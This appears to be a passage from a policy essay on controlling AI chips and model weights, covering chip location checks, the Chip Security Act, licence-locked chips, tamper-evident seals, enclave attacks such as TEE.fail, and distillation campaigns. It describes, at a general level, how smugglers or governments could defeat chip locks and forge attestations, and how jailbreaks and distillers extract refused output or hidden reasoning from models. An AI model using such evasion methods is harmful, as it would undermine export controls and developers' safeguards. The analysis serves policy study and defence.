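In this test, a chip can't seem closer than it is, but a busy network or an indirect cable route can easily make it seem farther away, so a slow reply doesn't show that anyone has moved it. A chip that doesn't reply at all may be in China, or it may be broken, switched off, or in a data centre that keeps its machines off the internet for security, so someone would have to make further enquiries.

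A quick reply also proves only that something with the chip's private key is nearby. Forwarding the message to a chip in China would take too long, but a smuggler who had extracted the key could use it to reply from another machine near the server. Like copy protection, the method therefore depends on keeping a secret from the owner of the machine that contains it, who in this case is the smuggler.

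The smuggler's motive would also be much stronger than a console owner's, because a server full of AI chips costs several hundred thousand dollars. But if every chip has its own key, the smuggler would have to extract each one separately. This advantage would disappear if someone found an extraction method that was easy to repeat, or if the manufacturer derived all the keys from one secret, as the designers of HDCP did.

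### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would make the Commerce Department require a check of this kind on advanced chips sent abroad. Members introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026. The "chip security mechanism" it requires doesn't have to be part of the chip. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), it could be an inspection of the building, a statement by the company, or a location signal that the chip sends when it comes online.

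*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a critique by a non-lawyer on the web forum LessWrong, notes that the act requires only one mechanism and lets the Commerce Department choose it. The committee's text requires "reliable verification" of whether a chip has gone somewhere forbidden, but only as far as is practicable with techniques feasible on the day the act becomes law. If the department wanted to do very little, it could perhaps accept a signed statement from the buyer.

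Rehman also found that the deadlines had become longer since the bill's introduction:

| Step | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Require a basic mechanism on exported chips | 180 days | 1 year |
| Set rules for reporting suspected diversion or tampering | 180 days | 1 year |
| Assess stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years |
| Require stronger mechanisms judged appropriate | Compulsory | Optional, within 2 years of the assessment |

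If the March version became law in December 2026, chips might not need a basic mechanism until December 2027, or a stronger one until the end of 2030. Rehman assumes that industry pressure caused the delay and wants Commerce to act well before the deadlines. Acting early seems reasonable for audits and software, which officials can correct later. The case for taking time is stronger for anything built into the chip, because a mistake there would stay in every chip already sold, like the errors in console boot ROMs.

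The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had reacted differently in private technical discussions, according to Newsroom America's summary of the interview. They said "yeah, of course we can do this", but never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. The claim rests on one politician's recollection of private meetings, but Nvidia was already selling a product that did part of what the bill would require.

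Supporters have tried to pass the bill as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. In November 2026 the Senate's version included it and two related bills, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). One, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The other, the Match Act, would press American allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment.

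Congress had not passed the defence act by 4 December 2026. Eastland reported that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed the day before to include all three bills, with few changes, and that leaders expected to release the final text within days. The White House could still lobby for changes. In 2025 it backed Nvidia's successful campaign to remove an earlier bill on chip exports from the defence act.

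### Nvidia's tracking software

Nvidia announced monitoring software called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025. Customers install a small open-source program on their servers, and the program sends data about each chip's health, use and location to a service that Nvidia runs. Nvidia says the software can't switch a chip off or change what it does. Jacobs wrote in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the software was unlikely to do much against smuggling, because anyone with smuggled chips could decline to install it.

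Nvidia has since made it harder to decline. Tom's Hardware reports that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to join before they could become official Nvidia partners, a status that brings better access to scarce chips. On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang appeared at a Senate hearing, Nvidia extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the US.

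Nvidia's overseas customers must use the software to show the bureau's inspectors which chips they have and where, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia will also visit them after delivery, but it hasn't said what happens to those who refuse. The software covers more than 100,000 chips so far, a small share of the millions that Nvidia sells.

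Newer chips provide better evidence than older ones. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that the software works on three generations of chips but offers attestation only on the latest two, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Attestation is a signed statement that the hardware is genuine and unaltered. The H100 and H200, which make up much of the hardware in the smuggling cases, belong to the older Hopper generation, so they lack attestation.

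The owner still controls the server and can remove the program, much as miners kept the faulty driver that switched off Nvidia's mining limit. But Nvidia had no reason to notice when one gaming card stopped updating, whereas it knows which customer bought each batch of AI chips. If a thousand chips stop reporting, the customer has to explain why before ordering more. The company in the Super Micro case would have faced this problem, because it kept ordering servers while earlier ones were allegedly going to China. The need to explain would be less of a deterrent to a front company that makes one large purchase and then disappears.

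Knowing where a chip is doesn't tell officials who is renting it. To find that out, they depend on the data centre's customer records, which are easier to falsify than a cryptographic signature.

### Cost, inspections and trust

The signal check should be cheap for chips that already contain suitable keys. Inspections cost more because someone has to travel to each site, and they would add to the demands on lawful buyers in the newly restricted countries, who already have to apply for licences and answer questions about their customers. A bank or hospital that keeps its servers offline would need an alternative to location signals, which is a good reason for the bill to allow more than one mechanism.

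Rehman's main complaint about inspections is that the bill calls them "periodic", so they need not be random or unannounced. A smuggler who knows the date can borrow servers or set out dummies to hide the missing ones. If 100 of the 1,000 servers that should be at a site are in China, an inspector who arrives without warning and picks 30 serial numbers at random has about a 96% chance of choosing at least one of the missing servers.

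Inspections help only if the inspector can recognise a fake. Looking at labels would not have exposed the dummies in the Super Micro case, but an inspector could switch on each chosen server and have its chips sign a fresh random number, which an empty box can't do. Combining inspections with signatures would be much stronger than using either alone, although the bill would not require Commerce to use both.

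Critics also warn that tracking will drive customers towards Chinese chips, especially Huawei's. The threat is limited outside China for now, because Huawei has struggled to make enough advanced chips even for Chinese buyers. The Match Act is meant to prolong that shortage by restricting the equipment that Chinese factories can buy. But the export controls also give Huawei a home market with little foreign competition and a strong reason to improve. If Huawei eventually sells good chips in large numbers, buyers who dislike American conditions will be able to buy from it instead, and the US will lose much of its control over the supply of AI chips.

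Foreign customers may reasonably ask what else an American company's software could do on their servers. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 to explain whether its H20 chip contained tracking or remote shutdown functions, and Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoors. Publishing the code of Fleet Intelligence lets customers check what it collects, but can't assure them about future laws. Foster told MIT Technology Review that he intends to introduce a stricter bill in 2027, under which an advanced chip would need a licence to operate, not just to leave the country.

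## AI chips that run only with a licence

Officials can use location checks to learn that an exported chip has gone missing, but not to stop anyone from using it. A chip that needed a regularly renewed licence would stop working after the licence ran out. Of the proposals for controlling AI hardware, licensing most resembles copy protection, because it puts a lock inside a machine that someone else owns.

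Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers developed the idea in *Secure, Governable Chips*, a January 2024 report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). They proposed that every high-end data-centre AI chip should contain a security module. The module would check that the chip had up-to-date software and, where the rules required one, a current licence. If either check failed, it would block the chip from operating. They compared this to the product licences that unlock commercial software.

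They also hoped such chips would make some export controls unnecessary. Export rules have to cover whole countries partly because officials lose control of a chip once it leaves the port. If officials could refuse to renew one dishonest buyer's licences, they might let American companies sell to more of the honest ones.

### How a licence would work

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* divides a licensing system into the licence itself, a meter that counts how much work the chip has done, and a throttle that slows or stops it. The system would work roughly like this:

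1. The manufacturer gives each chip a permanent device number and stores the licence provider's public key in memory that nobody can alter.
2. The licence provider, which could be the manufacturer or a regulator, sends the chip's operator a signed message. It contains the device number, a licence number and the amount of work the chip may do.
3. The chip checks the signature, so the operator can't write her own licence. It checks the device number, so she can't use one licence on two chips. It also rejects old licence numbers, so she can't use the same licence twice.
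4. The meter counts the work, perhaps in clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace everything a chip does.
5. When the chip has used up its allowance, it slows down or stops until it receives another licence.

According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, suggested cutting an unlicensed chip's performance to 1% of normal. At that speed, 100,000 unlicensed chips would do the work of 1,000 licensed ones.

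The chip only checks signatures, as a games console does, so unlike a DVD player it doesn't have to hide a key from its owner. It also doesn't have to recognise forbidden programs the way Nvidia's mining limiter did, because the licence covers everything the chip runs. The owner could still try to tamper with the meter or get round the throttle, so the hardware has to resist both.

Intel already sells something similar through Intel On Demand, a service whose customers buy licences to unlock functions already in their chips. This shows that a chip can check a licence reliably in ordinary business use. It is weaker evidence that the check would stop smugglers, who would have much more to gain from defeating it than Intel's customers do.

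### Proving what a chip is running

A licence provider may want to know what a chip has been doing before it renews the licence. Remote attestation, a signed statement of which software a machine is running, can tell it part of this. As in the timed location check, a distant party sends a random number and the hardware signs it with its own private key. Here the signature also covers the software:

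1. When the machine loads its software, the hardware calculates a short number from it. Any change to the software produces a different number.
2. The hardware signs this number together with the random one and returns both.
3. The distant party checks the signature and compares the software's number with that of an approved version.

Cloud companies already offer this to customers who don't want to trust them with sensitive data. The customer's program runs in a trusted execution environment, an encrypted area that the cloud company's software can't read or change. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the main processor and the GPU each provide a signed statement, and the GPU releases its session encryption keys only after both pass verification. Blackwell systems also encrypt the links between GPUs. Earlier Nvidia chips could protect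 a program on only one GPU, which was of little use for checking large training runs.

Knowing which software a machine loaded doesn't reveal how large a model it trained. To show that, the developer has to give an auditor detailed logs of the code and data, with signatures showing that the logs are genuine. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that a developer can also run other software without any attestation. Attestation can therefore prove that a developer did something, but it can't by itself show that she did nothing else. CNAS proposes combining attestation with licensing, so that a chip whose owner refuses a legally required check gets no new licence.

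### A supervisor in a sealed box

A simple licence either lets a chip run or doesn't. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called a flexHEG that could apply more detailed rules. A sealed, tamper-proof enclosure would hold each AI chip and a second processor, the guarantee processor, which would have access to all the data and instructions that enter or leave the chip.

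The guarantee processor could keep a running total of the computation that went into a model and report only that the total was below an agreed limit. It could also enforce rules, for example by stopping a large training run unless the developer tested the model for dangerous abilities along the way, or by encrypting a finished model so that it ran only on approved chips. Anyone from the chip's owner to a group of governments could set these rules.

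*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes the guarantee processor as a small "supervisor" that monitors every instruction and data transfer. Doctorow predicted that legislators would demand something very close to this. But he expected the supervisor to be hidden from the owner, whereas Petrie and colleagues want to publish the whole design so that rival governments can inspect it. They rely on the enclosure, not secrecy, to stop the owner from removing the supervisor.

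The guarantee processor would also block the chip unless it received regular updates, perhaps every three months. Unlike the miners who kept Nvidia's faulty driver, an owner who refused an update would soon have a useless chip.

The enclosure may be the hardest part to build. Sensors in its walls would detect an attempt to open it, and the device would erase its keys or permanently disable the chip. Companies already sell small cryptographic devices with such protection, and nobody has publicly broken the best ones. But an AI chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, about as much as a small electric heater, so air or liquid has to pass through the enclosure's walls to cool it. Technicians also couldn't open the enclosure for repairs. Sealing many chips in one large box would be easier than sealing each separately, but one failure might waste the rest, and an attacker who opened the box would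 reach all of them.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* concludes that governments can probably defeat the best current enclosures, and the cost per device is hard to estimate. It also estimates that encrypting all the fast traffic between chips would use about 3% of an H100's computing power. That is a modest burden for lawful users, although it excludes the price of the enclosure.

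Even a perfect flexHEG could monitor only what the chip computes. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model that looks for security flaws in a computer system. The chip can't determine whether someone will fix the flaws or exploit them.

### Thousands of small off-switches

A guarantee processor is a single target, and anyone who defeats it controls the chip. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) suggested scattering thousands of tiny locks across the chip. Each would control a small but essential circuit, such as one that adds numbers or routes data. An attacker would have to disable most of the locks without damaging the circuits beside them.

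Each lock, or "security block", starts with an allowance of zero when the chip powers on. The block generates a random number, which the operator forwards to the licence provider, and the provider returns a licence valid only for that number. The block checks the licence's signature and raises its allowance, which then falls by one with each operation it permits. When the allowance is zero, the block stops the circuitry it controls, making the chip's results useless.

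The chip stops unless it keeps receiving permission to continue. A smuggler could evade an "off" signal by keeping the chip offline in a shielded room. Since the allowance disappears when the power goes off, a smuggler who unplugged a chip and shipped it abroad would need a new licence on switching it back on. But the block can't detect which country it is in. Petrie leaves it to others to decide who should get a licence, so the provider would still need location checks or inspections to avoid renewing licences for a front company.

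Petrie estimates that each lock needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 locks would need fewer than 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls this transistor budget tight, because makers of bank cards have found that protecting such small circuits against physical attacks takes extra space.

If every chip had the same lock, a single design error could also defeat all ten thousand. Petrie therefore suggests putting several independently designed locks on each chip, some using different cryptography and some using none. The aim is to resist a secret project that has $1 billion and needs at least 10,000 chips. Such a project could spend up to $100,000 per chip, more than three times what a chip costs.

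### How close these mechanisms are

In the April 2026 paper *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Samar Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, rated 20 mechanisms by how close they are to deployment. He based his ratings on published research and chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed. A "currently deployable" mechanism has a working version, and a "near-term" one is something engineers could build without new fundamental research. One that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype, and a "speculative" one is only an idea. Some mechanisms have two ratings because one version is more advanced than another.

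| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
| Inspections of data centres | Currently deployable |
| Location checks by signal delay, in software | Near-term |
| Remote attestation with existing commercial hardware | Near-term |
| Remote attestation that could resist a government | Requires R&D |
| Counting operations on the chip | Requires R&D |
| FlexHEG guarantees | Requires R&D |
| Off-switches built into the chip | Requires R&D |
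| Training runs that need several parties' cryptographic approval | Speculative |

The mechanisms that work today mostly either report on companies that cooperate or rely on ordinary legal powers, such as export controls. Mechanisms that would bind an unwilling government are the least developed. CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to build hardware that is secure enough. Ansari adds another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If companies started in January 2027, licensed chips would be widespread between the middle of 2032 and the start of 2035.

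Older chips would keep working without licences. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) expects this to last for a substantial period even if every new chip needs a licence, though the uncontrolled share of computing power would fall as new chips come into service. Ansari warns that the opportunity to require licences could close before that happens, because the US and its allies can impose the requirement only while a few companies make nearly all the advanced chips.

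### The iPhone and the determined government

CNAS's evidence that such locks can work comes largely from devices already in use. The iPhone blocks unauthorised apps, Google remotely checks that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, and many multiplayer games use a security chip in the player's computer to prevent cheating. CNAS (2024) repeated the three examples that December.

Google's chips are the weakest example, because Google owns them and has no reason to defeat its own checks. The iPhone is the strongest, but its lock has held up much better against ordinary owners than against governments. CNAS's proposal would eventually have to withstand attacks by governments.

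A few months after CNAS published its proposal, the security researcher Chris Rohlf (2024) called the scheme "conceptually very similar" to DRM in its design, implementation and enforcement. He accepted that the part of the iPhone that protects its secrets had largely resisted attack. But he argued that anyone trying to evade an export control would invest far more than any jailbreaker, and that a government could buy many chips to practise on, search their software for mistakes and try to steal the designs. He concluded that the chips' protection would have to be nearly perfect to stay useful for long.

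Rohlf's most useful point is about how the cost of an attack grows with the number of chips. Suppose a government wants to unlock 100,000 of them. If it spends $5 million to find one flaw that opens every chip, it pays $50 a chip. If every chip instead has its own protection and takes $20,000 of laboratory work to unlock, the total is $2 billion. The shared flaw is a class break, like DeCSS, and using it is cheaper once the government wants more than 250 chips.

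The expensive attack could still be worthwhile. At roughly $30,000 each, 100,000 chips cost $3 billion, and unlocking them in the laboratory would raise the total to $5 billion. Some governments could afford that, but hardly any smugglers could. If each chip occupied one laboratory machine for a day, 100 machines would need 1,000 days to unlock them all, by which time the chips would be nearly three years older. A lock can therefore be useful even if a government can open it, provided that each chip takes substantial work to unlock.

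CNAS expects the security module to help with software flaws, because a chip that refuses to run without the latest version would force its owner to install the fix. This is an advantage over DVDs, which could not change after they left the factory. But it works only if the licence provider learns of the flaw before an attacker uses it to switch off the update requirement. Rohlf similarly says that chips in an opponent's hands will be harder to repair than ordinary software. A mistake in the permanent circuitry would be worse, because no update could remove it.

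Rohlf also argues that the locks give no protection unless every chip powerful enough to matter has one, because buyers will choose chips without them. This overstates the problem, since older chips without locks are limited in number and gradually become obsolete. But the objection is serious where a country can make its own chips. China had signalled plans to start at least 18 semiconductor projects in 2024, and a lock on Nvidia's chips would not restrict Huawei's.

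### What attacks on secure processors showed

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the security company Synkhronix announced TEE.fail, an attack on the processors that make remote attestation possible. The Hacker News (2025) reports that they spent under $1,000 to build a device that can read everything passing between a server's processor and its memory. Earlier research had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

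The researchers extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD processors, including some from fully updated machines that still counted as trustworthy. An attacker with those keys could forge attestation statements and defeat Nvidia's protection for AI programs, which relies partly on the main processor's statement.

One attack on secure enclaves requires physical access to the server and control of the core of its operating system. The attack then takes about three minutes, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). Two related attacks announced in the weeks before worked only on machines with an older type of memory. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers extracted a root secret from one generation of AMD server processors using software alone.

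SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD planned to release a fix for TEE.fail. Makers of these processors generally don't promise protection against sophisticated physical attacks, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes that Nvidia doesn't claim to offer it either. This is fairly reasonable for cloud customers, who mainly fear hackers and other tenants and can rely on the data centre's guards to keep strangers away from the servers. It doesn't help a regulator much, because the person the regulator suspects may own the building and employ the guards.

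The attacks weaken attestation much more than licensing. Attestation needs a private key inside the machine, and TEE.fail extracted such keys. A chip that checks licences with a public key holds no comparable secret. But if a licence provider relies on attestation to decide whether to renew, an owner who can forge attestations could break the rules and still obtain genuine licences, without tampering with the chip's licence check.

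Nobody has yet built a working off-switch for AI chips, so the absence of successful attacks is not evidence that off-switches are secure. Even a working system can go unbroken partly because few people have a strong reason to attack it, as the Xbox One's protection did for over twelve years. CNAS suggested starting with a public prize for anyone who finds flaws in the security features of existing AI chips, which would cost little and produce better evidence than comparisons with telephones.

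### Inspectors and broken seals

A government or treaty organisation could send inspectors to data centres, which are large, have known owners and often have cameras already, whereas a games company can't send inspectors to its customers' homes to check their consoles for tampering. With inspections, the hardware could be tamper-evident, showing that someone has opened it, instead of tamper-proof, which requires it to prevent this or stop working.

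CNAS considers tamper-evident chips a promising next step before fully tamper-proof ones. Tamper-evident chips probably wouldn't need a battery or a way to destroy themselves, and engineers could adapt the seals and cameras that nuclear inspectors already use. Some Cold War seals could apparently be defeated, but tampering with thousands of chips without leaving a trace would be difficult. If an owner had tampered with 1% of the chips in a data centre, an inspector who checked 300 at random would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one tampered chip.

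How strong the hardware needs to be depends on what its owner is willing to risk. CNAS describes three situations:

- In a minimally adversarial one, the owner won't spend much on an attack and badly wants to avoid discovery. An American cloud company with a reputation to lose might fit this description.
- In a covertly adversarial one, the owner will spend a great deal but still wants to avoid getting caught. This could be a government secretly breaking a treaty.
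- In an openly adversarial one, the owner will spend a very large amount and doesn't care who knows.

Existing attestation may be good enough for a cooperative company, even after TEE.fail, because a large effort to attack its own servers would be hard to hide from employees and regulators. Seals and inspections are most useful against a government that has signed a treaty and wants to appear to keep it. Ansari therefore compares the right standard to that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which tries to detect cheating with nuclear material but cannot make it physically impossible.

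Ansari thinks even governments couldn't afford to alter thousands of chips one by one. He is more worried that a government could plant a hidden weakness while a company is designing or manufacturing the chips. Every chip in the production run would then contain it, so the government would have a class break before the first chip was sold. Inspectors could look for such a weakness by taking some finished chips apart and comparing them with the published design.

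None of this helps much with smuggled chips. Inspectors can't visit a data centre they don't know about, and a broken seal doesn't deter a smuggler if no inspector will see it. The lock has to hold on its own, much as copy protection does on a device in someone's home, but against a far richer attacker. Export control may be the hardest use of on-chip controls, although CNAS proposed it as an especially promising early one. The exception is when the controls are an extra precaution on chips that officials have already decided to let a buyer have.

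### Who would hold the keys

Whoever issues the licences could shut down another country's AI systems, including those of its hospitals, banks and army, by refusing to renew their licences. Ansari considers this political problem the main objection to remote disablement, ahead of any technical one. American officials would probably see the power as a way to enforce export rules, but a buyer in India or Brazil could reasonably fear that they would use it in a trade dispute.

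Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that such a worldwide system would have "significant potential for abuse". They suggest that several major states should have to approve every rule, so that no single government could use the system for its own purposes. Alternatively, the chips could verify claims without enforcing anything, which would give governments no new power to coerce anyone. They add that governments would agree to a comprehensive system only if they believed AI was about as dangerous as nuclear weapons, in which case they would try to impose some kind of oversight anyway.

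Shared control would make abuse less likely, but if every major state had to agree, any one of them could block a new rule in an emergency. The United States would also have to give up part of an advantage that it alone now holds. A system that started as an American export control might never become a shared one, and buyers would have to decide whether to accept it before they knew whether it would.

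Governments could abuse licences at home too, by denying computing power to critics, and large AI companies could press for rules that only they could afford to follow. Supporters reply that the locks would affect very few people. High-end data-centre AI chips made up fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced in 2023, so ordinary computers could remain general-purpose. CNAS accepts, however, that some limited controls on consumer graphics cards might be useful if export rules came to cover them. Doctorow's warning about the growth of regulation is relevant because gaming cards would be an obvious gap in a licence system for data centres.

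Manufacturers might use the lock for their own purposes, which *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* mentions as an advantage. Some customers have connected large numbers of Nvidia's cheaper gaming chips to train AI, against the company's terms of service, and built-in controls could help Nvidia keep the gaming and AI markets separate. Its customers would see this differently. Lexmark's attempt to keep rival toner cartridges out of its printers shows how easily a company can use a security check to limit competition. A regulator could reduce this risk by issuing the licences itself, and lawmakers could forbid manufacturers to withhold them for commercial reasons.

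The licence provider's private key would be a new and very attractive target. Anyone who stole it could issue unlimited licences for every chip that relied on it, and if someone destroyed every copy, none of those chips could ever get another licence. A leak is a realistic risk, since Sony accidentally gave away its signing keys and the master key for HDCP ended up on the internet. Petrie recommends dividing the key among several organisations that must act together, storing backups in different places and using a different key for each batch of chips. These precautions would limit the damage from a theft but make the licence provider more complicated to run.

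Owners of data centres that stay offline for security might also worry that the blocks' random numbers contain hidden information. Petrie estimates that these numbers would amount to about 10 kilobytes of outgoing data. An employee could carry that out on a storage device after the owner had examined it, although hidden information is hard to detect in random-looking numbers.

Honest operators would also depend on the licence provider's computers. If a chip costs $30,000 and lasts five years, a failure that stopped 100,000 chips would waste about $1.6 million of hardware a day, not counting customers' losses. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, to leave time for repairs. But because the allowance returns to zero when a chip loses power, a data centre recovering from a power cut would need new licences for all its chips at once.

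## Keeping control of AI model weights

AI chips have to be manufactured and shipped, but the model that runs on them is a file. Anyone who has the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can copy them exactly, as they could a digital film. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive.

However, an AI developer can run a model on its own servers and send customers only the answers, so they never hold the weights and have no copy protection to break. A film studio has to deliver the film itself, even when streaming, so the customer's player also needs the decryption key.

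### Control at the server

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and they run separate programs called classifiers that check questions and answers for anything the model should have refused. They also check and limit who can use the models. Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, doesn't sell access in China and can require the owner of a suspicious account to prove their identity.

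AI companies offer some abilities only to selected customers. In September 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced that its GPT-6 Astra model had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability under the company's own safety rules. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI limited the full abilities to a small group of testers. Anthropic similarly built Fable 5, which it sells to the public, on Mythos, a model with more restricted access.

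Users sometimes get past the refusals with prompts called jailbreaks. A published jailbreak is a class break, because anyone can paste it in. But the developer can block it for every customer without waiting for anyone to install an update, and can close the accounts of people who keep trying. Microsoft could do neither about a mistake in the boot ROM of a console it had sold.

### Eighteen days without Fable

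When everyone depends on one company's server, a government can also cut off access through that company. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn 2026) reports that the letter containing the order arrived at 5:21 pm and that Anthropic disabled both models for all customers that evening, arguing that the order's scope left it no choice.

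Officials had told Anthropic that they were reacting to a jailbreak of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and would produce similar results from models other companies were still selling. The department withdrew the order on 30 June, after what Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) calls an 18-day standoff. According to DW, Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them.

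Kahn cites a security researcher, Peter Girnus, who noted that earlier software export controls, such as those on encryption in the 1990s, had generally failed. The comparison doesn't fit this order very well, because PGP was already on thousands of foreign computers when officials began to investigate it, while customers had no copies of Fable 5. The order worked faster than most restrictions on software, but it also did more harm to lawful users.

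The government had earlier tried to control the weights themselves. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with exceptions for open-weight models and for companies from close allies. Companies had until 15 May to comply, but on 13 May the department announced that it would rescind the rule.

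### How weights get out

A developer can lose control of a model's weights by releasing them or through a leak or theft. A rival can also copy much of what the model does without obtaining the weights.

The best-known leak involved LLaMA, a group of language models that Meta announced in February 2023. Meta offered the weights to approved researchers under a licence that forbade commercial use. About a week later somebody posted a download link on the web forum 4chan. Meta sent takedown notices to websites, but within days programmers had the smallest model running on ordinary laptops. The licence still gave companies a reason not to use the leaked models until July, when Meta released a successor that most businesses could use for free.

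In January 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked an older model. Mistral had given that customer early access to the file, so, like the studios, it had to trust everyone who held a copy.

Keeping the weights on a few guarded servers removes that problem, but hackers and dishonest employees could still steal them. A 2024 RAND study listed 38 kinds of attack that could expose weights. It concluded that stopping the most capable governments was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it aimed to stop criminals, corporate spies and most other attackers, but said that the most sophisticated state hackers were outside that aim.

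One of Anthropic's measures limits how fast data can leave the servers that hold the weights, so that such a large file takes a long time to steal. A thief could copy a terabyte in a little over two hours at a billion bits a second, but would need more than nine days at ten million, which gives security staff much longer to notice. The limit need not inconvenience customers much, because text answers are tiny compared with the weights.

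### Copying a model through its answers

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. In March 2023 researchers at Stanford University used an OpenAI model to produce 52,000 examples of instructions and responses, then trained the smallest leaked LLaMA model on them. The resulting assistant cost less than $600 to make and behaved much like OpenAI's model in their first tests.

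CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes four ways a rival can use a stronger model's output:

- It can collect answers as new training material.
- It can collect the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, which shows the student how to reach a result.
- It can have the stronger model remove errors and duplicates from its existing data.
- It can have the stronger model grade the student's attempts, so that the student learns which ones worked.

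Developers use all of these legitimately on their own models, often to make smaller and cheaper versions. The dispute is about rivals who use them on a developer's models without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

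By September the numbers were much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes campaigns by seven Chinese companies and gives counts for five of them. The periods differ, so the last column gives the average count per day.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges observed | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
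| Moonshot AI | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

These are Anthropic's own counts, and nobody outside the company has published the account records behind them. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. But OpenAI and Google have reported similar campaigns, and American security agencies agree with the companies. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six firms and calls distillation the core of their development strategy.

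It is harder to tell how much the copying helps. CNAS relies on an estimate that the 16 million exchanges Anthropic reported in February contained 150 to 400 billion tokens (the fragments of text that models process). A third of this would be about 8 to 21 times the 6.4 billion tokens in one of the datasets that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, not orders of magnitude more, as CNAS says. DeepSeek accounted for only about 150,000 of the exchanges, or 1%. If these were of average length, it collected between 1.4 and 3.8 billion tokens, fewer than in the dataset it already had.

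DeepSeek's campaign in July was about 80 times as large, so we can't infer much about its newer models from the February figures. CNAS admits that measuring the benefit properly would mean training the same model twice, with and without the copied data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. It argues instead that competitive companies wouldn't put in so much effort without a benefit, which is a persuasive reason to think distillation helps but doesn't show how much.

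Some people in the industry think the alarm is exaggerated. *The distillation panic*, a post on the blog Interconnects, calls distillation a standard technique and says its use on closed models has long been a grey area. Nathan Lambert, who writes the blog, helps build the Olmo models, which learned partly from closed ones. When an OpenAI lawyer asked Elon Musk in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, Musk answered that AI companies generally do this.

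Authors and publishers see some irony in the complaint. *distilling the arguments down* compares OpenAI and Anthropic with writers who object to companies training competing products on their work. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. This weakens the companies' claim to sympathy, but it doesn't address their safety argument that a student model can learn a teacher model's abilities without its safeguards.

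The student is not an exact copy, and a rival still needs a good model to start from and chips to train it on. The rival also has to keep collecting answers as new models appear, much as the makers of Blu-ray copying software had to keep finding keys. But if the rival publishes the student's weights, as most leading Chinese companies do with their models, anyone can download what the student learned.

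### Defending the answers

Developers mainly try to protect the model's reasoning. They show customers only a summary of it, so distillers look for ways to make the model output it in full. According to Anthropic's September account, one company tested more than twelve thousand requests, each with a different technique, and then made large-scale use of the few that worked.

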